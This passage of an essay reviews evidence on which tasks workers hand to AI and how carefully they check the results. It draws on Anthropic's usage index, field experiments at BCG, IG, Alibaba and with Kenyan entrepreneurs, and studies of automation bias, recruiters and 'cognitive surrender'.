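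Claude judged success from the transcript alone, so its ratings couldn't reflect errors discovered later, such as a wrong figure found in a report after a week. Appel and colleagues checked its judgements against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback, and describe the measures as right in direction but not exact. If an AI misses its own mistake while doing a task, it may well miss it again while grading, which would make success rates too high. The comparison between simple and complex tasks could also be inaccurate if mistakes are harder to spot in complex work.

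Even a perfect measure of success wouldn't show how reliable Claude is at all the tasks people could have brought to it, because users choose what to bring. If Claude could do 67% of people's tasks and they brought all of them, its success rate would be 67%. The rate would be the same if Claude could do only 40% of their tasks but people left out two thirds of the ones it would fail (40 successes out of 60 attempts). The second group chooses far better, but the index can't distinguish the two. The gentle decline in success as tasks get more complex could therefore mean that Claude copes well with hard tasks, or that people are careful about which hard tasks they give it.

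### Whether people hand over the drudgery

The tasks people bring to Claude seem to be more demanding than most work, though you might expect simpler ones if people mainly handed over drudgery. Appel and colleagues trained a model to predict from a task's description how many years of schooling it requires. The average prediction was 14.4 years for tasks that appear in Claude's records and 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy. They also estimate that AI saves proportionally more time on complex tasks, even after accounting for its higher failure rate on them, so people may have good reason to bring them.

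Workers may still be choosing to hand over the tasks they dislike. Programmers and other graduates use Claude a lot, and the dullest task in a graduate's job may still require a degree. To test this, researchers would have to compare the tasks people hand over with the tasks the same people keep. Anthropic's survey of its own staff came close, but its figure for work they wouldn't have enjoyed covers only work they did with Claude.

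Appel and colleagues also calculated how each job would change without the tasks Claude does. On average, the remaining tasks would require less schooling, which they call a "net deskilling effect". Travel agents would lose tour planning (13.5 years of schooling) and keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payments (11.5). In some jobs, the remaining tasks would require more schooling. Property managers, for example, would lose record-keeping (12.8) and keep negotiations and meetings with boards.

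The calculation is about the content of jobs, whereas deskilling elsewhere in this discussion means that people forget how to do a task, such as planning a tour. The calculation also assumes that AI entirely takes over any task that appears in the records, but in 52% of Claude.ai conversations people worked on the task with Claude, asked it to explain something or had it comment on their own work. Years of schooling are also a rough measure of skill. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker counts as a low-education task, but most people would want someone trained to do it.

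Later editions suggest the mix of tasks is changing. By February 2026, the average schooling needed to understand a request on Claude.ai had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the average hourly wage for the kind of work people brought from $49.30 to $47.90. Anthropic says this was mostly because people asked more simple factual questions, such as ones about sports results, and because coding was moving to the API. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. So these declines don't show that workers had started to hand over simpler parts of their jobs.

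The June 2026 edition links usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Just over half mentioned automating the tedious parts of their jobs when asked what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like in ten years. People who more often gave Claude whole tasks also thought that AI could do more of their work on its own. Anthropic points out that people may delegate because they believe AI is capable, or may learn that it is capable by delegating. The sample leaves out people who rarely use Claude, so we can learn little from it about workers who gave up after a bad experience.

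How much people delegate also varies with the product they use. In the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Users left more of the decisions to Claude in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and the overall gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate. But if the product itself causes the difference, some delegation that seems to be driven by dislike of a task or the AI's reliability may be driven by convenience.

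### An experiment that could separate dislike from reliability

The surveys show that people want to hand over tasks they don't enjoy and tasks they trust AI with. The usage records show which tasks people bring to one company's AI and, by the AI's own estimate, roughly how often it succeeds. Neither source can show whether dislike or reliability matters more to a worker's choice, because no one randomly varied how unpleasant a task was while holding the AI's reliability fixed.

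An experiment could do this by making the same task more boring for some people than for others. Take two office tasks of similar difficulty, such as sorting customer complaints by topic and checking invoices against orders. Each participant first spends half an hour on one of them, chosen at random, so that it becomes stale while the other stays fresh. The researchers also choose at random which task the AI does well (right 95% of the time) and which it does badly (70%). This creates all four combinations:

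| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stale task | Like A | Like B |
| Fresh task | Like C | A task that both motives favour keeping |

Participants then work through a mix of both tasks for a fixed time, choosing for each item whether to do it or hand it over. They earn money for every correct result, and handing an item over doesn't let them leave early. As in the reminder experiments, the researchers impose each method in some rounds to measure each participant's speed and accuracy with and without AI. They need these measurements because half an hour of practice, besides boring people, should make them faster and more accurate at the stale task, which gives them more reason to keep it. If they still hand it over more often, dislike is a likely reason, provided the imposed rounds show that they haven't become too tired to do it well.

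Suppose participants hand over 90% of boring tasks that the AI does reliably, 60% of boring tasks that it does unreliably, 50% of other tasks that it does reliably and 20% of the rest. Boredom then raises delegation by 40 percentage points on average (from 35% to 75%), and reliability raises it by 30 (from 40% to 70%). This difference wouldn't show that boredom matters more in general, because the size of each effect depends on how boring the researchers made the task and how far apart they set the AI's two success rates.

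A fairer comparison would measure accuracy and boredom in the same units. The researchers could tell participants the AI's accuracy, vary it from round to round, and find the accuracy at which each person starts to delegate each task. For example, a participant might be right 85% of the time on both tasks, but hand over the fresh one only when the AI is right more than 85% of the time and the stale one whenever it is right more than 75% of the time. She will then give up as many as ten correct answers in every hundred to avoid the boredom. If each correct answer earns 20 cents, avoiding the boredom is worth 2 cents an item to her.

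A second group wouldn't be told the AI's accuracy and would have to judge it from the AI's answers. Before choosing, they would estimate how often the AI is right on each task and how long each method takes. If people think the AI is better at whichever task they are tired of, dislike is distorting their beliefs. Being tired of a task should then affect their choices more than it affects those of the group that knows the true figures. If the effect is the same in both groups, people are probably knowingly accepting lower accuracy to get a break from the task.

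Sorting complaints for half an hour is less unpleasant than a chore someone has hated for years, so the experiment might understate the role of dislike. It might also overstate it, because losing 20 cents is easier to accept than making a mistake in front of a client. Researchers could repeat the experiment with larger payments and longer spells of the stale task to see which bias is larger.

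## What happened when workers used AI on unsuitable tasks

The harm from handing over task B depends on how much worse the AI makes the result. The loss of 10 in the earlier example was invented, but field experiments have measured the effects on real workers. Researchers chose the tasks in some of these experiments, while in others people decided what to use AI for.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

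The best-known experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of its consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). The consultants had good reason to try hard because their results could affect their annual bonuses.

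About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple instructions.

The others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be hard for GPT-4. The consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

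| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: how coherent the argument was (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

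AI improved the work on the shoe tasks in every way the researchers measured. On the brand case, consultants who used AI worked faster and argued more coherently, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Even the wrong recommendations were better argued with AI than without it. The consultants who had also received training did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. They also finished fastest, so the training may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 too much.

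Lijo's break-even measure divides the time saved by the extra errors. On the brand case, GPT-4 alone saved about 7 minutes and added 14 wrong recommendations per hundred. When workers also received training, it saved about 11 minutes and added 24. In both cases, using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 50 minutes to deal with. Wrong advice to a chief executive about which brand to invest in would usually cost the company far more than 50 minutes of work.

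The 19-point drop in accuracy measures the effect of having AI available. Accuracy would probably have fallen much further if the consultants had handed over the whole case. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given only the instructions and the materials, so most of the consultants who got the case right with AI must have guided it, overruled it or ignored it.

The experiment also measured the effects of delegating too little to AI. Consultants who did the shoe tasks without AI scored about 1.4 points lower on quality and took about 20 minutes longer than those who used it. The scores depend on the graders' judgement, but people with experience in shoe design later regraded the answers and found a slightly larger gain from AI.

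Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier". People do better with AI on tasks inside the frontier and worse on tasks outside it, and tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on different sides. Because the definition depends on how people perform with AI, the same task can lie outside the frontier for a careless user and inside it for one who reads the interviews properly.

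The experiment is still good evidence that using AI on the wrong task can do real damage, but it's a poor guide to which tasks those are today. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, which was almost three years old when a journal published the study in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has since overtaken human experts across a wide range of clearly bounded tasks whose results people can evaluate, a description that fits the brand case fairly well. According to the same review, AI's abilities remain uneven, and people are still better at staying reliable over long tasks and at judging how likely they are to be right.

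An AI's uneven ability may itself lead workers to delegate the wrong tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, workers hand over some work that their organisation would rather they kept, as they do in Huang and colleagues' model. They do this more when the AI's ability is more uneven, because its overall score then overstates how well it does the work they give it.

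### Using AI outside one's expertise

Whether a task suits AI may depend on which worker does it. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help people do work that normally belongs to another occupation. Employees of IG, a British financial technology company, outlined and then wrote an article for its website. Some were randomly chosen to have access to the company's own AI tools.

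*Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (bobmorris.biz) describes a study of 78 participants in three groups: web analysts, who regularly wrote the kind of article the study assigned; marketing specialists, who did related work; and technology specialists (data scientists and software developers), who did nothing similar. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the web analysts wrote much better outlines than the other two groups without AI, but that the three groups' outlines were about equally good with it. Marketing specialists with AI also wrote articles about as good as the web analysts', but technology specialists with the same tools did worse.

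Interviews suggested that this happened because the technology specialists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut the marketing language, made the text too short for search engines and removed the lines that invite readers to act. One data scientist had trouble understanding the AI's suggestions and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

Candelon and Bojinov conclude that AI can't replace knowledge of the field. This may well be true of editing, but it doesn't mean the technology specialists should have used AI less. If their edits made good drafts worse, they might have done better to leave the drafts alone. Grading the unedited drafts alongside the edited ones would test this. The study was also small. If its 78 participants were split evenly by occupation and AI use, each of the six groups had only 13 people, so there could be a fairly large difference between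 groups reported as "about equally good".

Anthropic staff had a rule of delegating simple tasks outside their expertise. The rule therefore seems to work for an outline, which even a beginner can judge, but less well for a finished article that the worker has to edit.

### Entrepreneurs who chose what to ask

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided what people worked on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya who made that choice themselves. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. Half got unlimited use of an AI adviser, based on GPT-4, through WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. Owners could ask the adviser about anything to do with their business, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The researchers then surveyed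 everyone's profits and revenue four times over about two months.

On average, the AI adviser had no clear effect. But among owners whose businesses had done better than the median before the experiment, those with the adviser did about 15% better than those without it. Among the weaker half, those with the adviser did about 8% worse. The loss for weaker businesses and the difference between the two halves were statistically significant, but the gain for stronger businesses fell just short of significance. The exact percentages are uncertain because the owners reported their own figures and their incomes varied a lot from month to month.

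In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker businesses did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They scored each question by whether its wording was closer to a sample question from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. One owner whose question scored near the troubled end was losing customers to a competitor who had changed his prices. Another, whose question scored near the opposite end, had a thriving cereal shop and wanted to expand it.

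The evidence for this was weak. Weaker businesses' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled end, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.47. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because businesses with poor sales have more trouble to ask about. Being in more trouble also doesn't necessarily make a business more likely to get bad advice from the AI.

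Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation in a later draft. They trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was one of the stronger or weaker ones. It was right 49% of the time, and a model that used the AI's answers was right 48% of the time, both no better than chance. Owners of stronger and weaker businesses had apparently asked similar questions and received similar advice.

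The later explanation is that stronger and weaker businesses acted on different suggestions. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report that about 53% of weaker businesses with AI mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, compared with 41% of those without it. Such changes can lose money if they don't bring in enough extra sales. Stronger businesses with AI more often described changes specific to their situations, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, also attributes the gap to which advice people followed.

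This is less convincing given a figure in the appendix: 55% of stronger businesses without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the share of weaker businesses with AI. Discounts and advertising therefore can't be bad for businesses in general. They might still be bad for struggling ones, but the experiment doesn't test that. The researchers also looked for both explanations only after seeing the results, which is a reason to be cautious about the second one too.

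If the later explanation is right, the owners of the weaker businesses made worse choices about which of the AI's suggestions to follow, not about which tasks to give it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that using AI freely can harm people than that people ask it for help with the wrong things. The owners also had to carry out the advice themselves, so they delegated less than a worker who has AI write a report.

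### Customer service agents who chose when to use AI

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a choice closer to everyday delegation. In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba took 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. In each chat, agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

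Agents used the assistant in about 22% of chats. About 18% of agents never used it, while 6% used it in every chat. Agents with less experience, lower ratings or slower chats used it more, so the people with the most to gain seem to have used it most.

An agent might turn to AI only in easy chats, or only in hard ones, so comparing chats with and without it would be misleading. Ni and colleagues instead compared all agents who had access with all those who didn't. They then estimated the effect of using the assistant, in essence by

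effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access

Using the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale and shortened chats by about 4%. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of all chats. The assistant had no clear effect on this rate, which is a better test of whether the agent had solved the problem.

The best fifth of agents, judged by their earlier ratings, did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. Agents handled several chats at once, and when the best ones used AI, they spent longer away from each chat and kept customers waiting. These delays may have been the main problem, rather than the AI's suggestions. But Alibaba partly matches customers to agents by past performance, so the best agents may also have had different kinds of chat.

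These agents could have ignored the assistant, but they used it and did worse. This suggests that they misjudged when it would help, or that they valued something other than ratings and solved problems, such as ease. The experiment doesn't show which chats they should have handled alone. The assistant used language models from 2023, so its suggestions were probably much worse than a current system's. But a better model wouldn't necessarily stop agents from neglecting one chat while they deal with another.

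A more recent experiment suggests that firms delegate too little to AI. *Mapping AI into Production* studied 515 fast-growing startups, all of which received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

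The other firms had the same tools, so they had probably missed some valuable uses. But the revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, and a few unusually good results can raise an average a lot. The experiment also measured how firms performed, not the quality of each piece of work, so some of the new uses may have been poor, with better ones more than making up for them.

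### How costly and how common poor choices are

The total harm from over-delegation depends on how often workers give AI an unsuitable task and how much they lose each time, but none of these experiments measures both.

| Experiment | Who decided what to use AI for | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG consultants | Researchers set the tasks | The effect of AI on a suitable and an unsuitable task | How often consultants would choose AI for the unsuitable kind |
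| IG employees | Researchers set the tasks | Whether AI makes up for missing expertise | How often people take on such work |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Participants | The combined effect of everything they used AI for | Which uses did harm |
| Alibaba agents | Participants, chat by chat | How often they used AI, and its average effect | Which chats they should have handled alone |

Based on the BCG result, a consultant who did 100 tasks with AI would make about one extra wrong recommendation if 5 of the tasks were like the brand case (5 × 0.19), and about five if 25 were. The experiment can't show which number is closer to the truth, because the researchers tested only one task, which they chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

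Even when a study lets people choose how to use AI, the average result can hide the harm from poor choices. In Kenya, half the businesses gained 15% and the other half lost 8%, which averages to a gain of 3.5%, too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. Good and bad uses of AI can also cancel out within one person's work. METR's first trial with software developers showed that access to AI slowed them down overall, but not which uses caused the slowdown.

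Companies can also decide for workers which tasks go to AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a second Alibaba experiment, with 647 workers. The treatment group supervised an AI agent in chats that were eligible for AI and handled the rest themselves. Comparing this sorting with workers' own choices would show how well workers choose, if both groups had the same chats and the same AI.

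A more direct test would be to ask workers which tasks they want to delegate to AI, then randomly make them do some of those tasks themselves. If those tasks turned out better than the ones they were allowed to delegate, the difference would measure how much their mistaken delegation hurt the work. Randomly making workers delegate some of the tasks they wanted to keep would measure under-delegation in the same way.

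The size of the problem will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test. The BCG experiment shows that using AI on an unsuitable task can make the results much worse, and that refusing to use it on a suitable task forgoes a substantial benefit. As AI improves, more tasks become suitable, so a worker who gives it the same work as before should make fewer harmful choices. But workers may also give it harder work, as Anthropic's staff did during 2025, and the share of unsuitable tasks could then stay the same or even rise.

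## How the choice of task affects checking

A worker who hands over task B still has to decide how carefully to check the result. In the earlier example, thorough checking raised the success rate on B from 70% to 94%, enough to turn a bad choice into a good one. But her reason for handing over the task may affect how well she checks it. If she wanted to avoid the work, she has the same reason to avoid checking, which is more of that work. She may instead have picked the task because its results are easy to verify, as some of Anthropic's staff said they do, in which case she already planned to check them.

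### Why disliked tasks might get the least checking

In this example, two workers each bear half of the harm from errors, so a right result on task B is worth 50 to each of them. Thorough checking takes effort worth 10 and raises the success rate by 24 percentage points, which is worth 12 to each worker. One worker doesn't mind the task. The other hates it, and avoiding it is worth 15 to her on top of the effort saved. A thorough check takes half as much effort as doing the task by hand, so we assume it brings back half of the unpleasantness (7.5).

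| | Worker who doesn't mind B | Worker who hates B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from delegating without checking | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Gain from delegating and checking | 4.5 | 12 |
| Best choice for her | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
| Chance that the result is right | 94% | 70% |

Both workers know the same facts, face the same incentives, and delegate B, so a record of which tasks they delegate would show no difference between them. Dislike could therefore do more harm by making workers check poorly than by changing which tasks they delegate.

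The example assumes that checking a task is unpleasant in the same way as doing it. That seems right for an expense claim, where checking means going through the same receipts. But someone who dreads a blank page may like editing a draft. Programmers who love writing code may find it tedious to read the AI's, and most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found much of their supervision work very demanding. Programmers who love writing code might therefore check worst on the tasks they used to enjoy. People who delegate to save time also have a reason to skip the check, whether or not they dislike the task.

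### Automation bias and sensible trust

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and to ignore contradictory information, even when that information is correct. Researchers first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a spell-checker's "correction" of a word that was right. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

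Accepting an AI's mistakes isn't enough to show automation bias. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 routine emails, and a mistake takes five minutes to fix. Spending a minute checking each email would take 1,000 minutes and save five, so a worker who never checks them is choosing sensibly, even though she lets every mistake through. Another worker may skip the check because she overestimates the AI's accuracy. She is wrong, but she would check more if she knew the true error rate. Automation bias is the better description when a worker accepts a wrong figure while the correct one is open on her screen.

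An experiment can rule out sensible trust by using an AI that is usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes such an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that got most of these questions wrong. People without AI answered 27% correctly and said they didn't know 44% of the time. People with AI answered 9% correctly and said they didn't know only 3% of the time. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures with AI to 16% and 8%.

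Relying on this AI was clearly a bad strategy, but it may not have looked like one. Chatbots can answer many questions about films, and someone who had found them good at plots and casts could reasonably expect them to be good at uniforms too. Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of wrong generalisation. So the experiment shows that people deferred when they shouldn't have, but they may have done so because they were wrong about the AI.

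### Recruiters who worked with better and worse AI

If people check less because they trust the AI, a more accurate AI should get less scrutiny. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

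He randomly gave recruiters no AI or one of three levels of AI advice, and told them how accurate it was. The AI was a prediction program, not a chatbot. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, if any, and learned after each whether they were right. The results come from the remaining 32, on which they got no feedback.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Time per application |
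|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the better AI doesn't appear to have reduced their effort. The less accurate AI made people work longer, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice against their own opinion. These recruiters didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they mostly spent the extra time on information they would have looked at anyway.

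The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. The gap was at the edge of statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision. Neither group did worse than the recruiters without AI. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that recruiters with high-quality AI did do worse than those without it, in a passage Jason Collins (2024) quotes on his blog.

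Recruiters who had the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations, so on the whole they overruled it too often. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get more from people by giving them a less accurate AI, but in this experiment a firm would have got the best results by following the 85% accurate AI without any recruiters.

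His theory still explains how better AI could make results worse. In his model, a person can either make an effort and be certain of the right answer or accept the AI's answer. Suppose she dislikes the effort as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in her chance of being right. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right about a candidate, she makes the effort and gets the answer right. If a better AI has a 92% chance, she accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time. Her choice is sensible both times, so this isn't automation bias. It resembles the conflict of interest in Huang and colleagues' model of checking, since the firm may care about the errors more than she does.

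The 75% AI added about 16 seconds per application for recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before, and 7 seconds for the others. With the almost perfect AI, recruiters who were highly experienced in hiring improved by 11 percentage points and the rest by 17, apparently because the experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule it. These comparisons split an already small sample, but they fit the idea that scrutiny helps only if the AI makes mistakes that the person can spot.

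### Copying answers that take seconds to check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied checking in a setting where it should be easy. In three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

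Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% right when its answers were wrong.

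Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. If access to the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.53). Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), and those who got more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

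Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. This probably overcounts. More than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, so some of those who copied "10 cents" would have said it anyway. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

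If the chatbot gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, people who had it would get about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without it. But they could have done much better by checking its answers, which takes a few seconds for a puzzle like the bat and ball. This shows a risk in the rule of delegating tasks that are easy to verify. People may not verify even an easy task, because they look for an error only if they suspect one.

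People who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition, should be more willing to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people high in this trait used the chatbot less and solved more puzzles when it was wrong. But among people who consulted the chatbot, need for cognition didn't reliably predict who followed its advice in either of the first two experiments. When all three experiments were pooled, people who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had about half the odds of copying a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. People who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had more than four times the odds of copying.

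This is some evidence that people who dislike thinking check less, but trust seems to matter more, as the wrong-beliefs view would predict. Need for cognition is also a general trait, so measuring it can't show whether someone is less careful when checking expense claims she hates than reports she enjoys.

Shaw himself doubts that distaste for effort is the main cause. He told Dunham (2026), in *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*, that reinforcement was more likely. People accept an AI's answer, get a good result or finish sooner, and repeat this until it becomes a habit. Gabriella Kellerman of BCG told Dunham that she had seen people rely too much on AI for specific tasks but had seen no sign of an overall distaste for effort. If habit is the cause, people should check least on the tasks where AI has served them well so far, whether or not they like those tasks.

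### Confidence in AI and reported critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks they had used it for, rather than laboratory puzzles, and said whether they had thought critically while doing each one. They also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

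Participants reported thinking critically on 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to do so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Among those who described what they did, 125 mentioned comparing the output with objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with other sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 mentioned looking up the references the AI gave.

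The link with confidence could come about in several ways:

- Trusting the AI makes people check less.
- Checking less keeps people confident, because they don't find the errors.
- Easy tasks give people confidence in the AI and also leave less to think critically about.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and for people's general trust in AI, but two tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. Their survey also counted planning the task and rewording the request as "critical thinking", so it measured more than checking. Because they surveyed people at only one time, their results can't show whether the confidence or the lack of checking came first. Dell'Acqua's experiment is better evidence of cause, because he randomly assigned which recruiters got the more accurate AI.

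The participants' explanations are more relevant to whether disliking a task affects how carefully people check it. They described engaging less critically with routine or low-stakes tasks, and some simply relied on the AI for these. That is sensible when little is at stake. It is more worrying when the task is routine, because people often find routine work dull, and dull work can have high stakes, as with the legal documents in Ghia and colleagues' study. Some participants also gave reasons unrelated to dislike. They were short of time, didn't see checking as part of their job, or didn't know enough about the subject to improve the AI's answer.

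### What light editing means

Workers usually change little of what AI gives them. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks in July 2026 (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, Epoch AI, 2026). Respondents used 66% of the AI's outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially reworked or mostly redid 5%. Only 6% of outputs were completely unedited. Ipsos (2026) drew the sample at random from the population, so the survey should represent US workers better than surveys of volunteers do.

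The figure of 66% could mean that the AI usually does good work or that people rarely notice when it doesn't. As a simplification, suppose workers edit heavily only when they find a serious problem. Then

share of outputs heavily edited = share with serious problems × share of those problems that workers notice

If a third of outputs had serious problems and workers noticed all of them, workers would heavily edit that third and no output would go out with a serious problem. Workers would also heavily edit a third of outputs if two thirds had serious problems and they noticed the problems in half of those, but then another third would go out with serious problems.

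The amount of editing is a poor measure of checking in other ways too. A worker may spend an hour comparing a table with its sources and find nothing to change. Lee and colleagues likewise note that people may reuse AI output unedited after judging it carefully. Correcting a misplaced decimal point can also matter more than extensive changes to tone. Epoch AI warns that editing isn't a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent link between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

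Some workers notice problems and leave them in. According to HR Dive, 39% of workers in a survey by the careers company Zety said workslop was completely unacceptable and was corrected. Another 31% said it was unacceptable but tolerated, and 21% said people overlooked it as long as deadlines were met. If this is typical, helping workers detect poor work won't be enough to fix the problem.

SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026. Of the 41% who used AI for work, 44% described their output as "AI slop", though they may have meant the drafts they started from rather than the work they handed in. Only half of workers were confident or very confident in what AI gave them, and another 27% were somewhat confident. Even so, SHRM announced in July that directors reported saving nine hours a week, managers seven, and staff who don't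 manage anyone four. Senior people may save more time because they can leave more of the checking to others.

Correcting the AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, reported by Quartz, 85% said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. Workday estimated that they lost about 37% of that time to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. If the same share applied to the four hours in SHRM's survey, and those hours didn't already allow for corrections, an ordinary employee would lose about an hour and a half and keep two and a half.

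Spending less time correcting AI output isn't always better, although Workday's term for this lost time, a "tax", implies that it is. A worker who never checks the output would report no time spent correcting it and the largest savings. The analyst in Lijo's example who read the brief, liked it and finished in six minutes would appear highly productive in either survey.

### What makes people check more

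In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected a chatbot's wrong advice more often when they earned a bonus for correct answers and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The bonus for each correct answer was $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery. The other group got no bonus or feedback. Each of the 450 participants also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
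|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, without making them more suspicious of good advice. However, people who got pay and feedback also did much better when working without the chatbot, so they may have tried harder at everything. Wrong advice still left them about 19 percentage points below their level without the chatbot, compared with about 12 points in the other group. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

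In an office, feedback is the harder of the two to provide because somebody has to find out the right answer. A manager could recheck a random sample and tell workers what they missed. If a recheck takes ten minutes and she rechecks one output in 20, she spends an average of half a minute per output. That is worth the time for contracts but probably not for routine emails.

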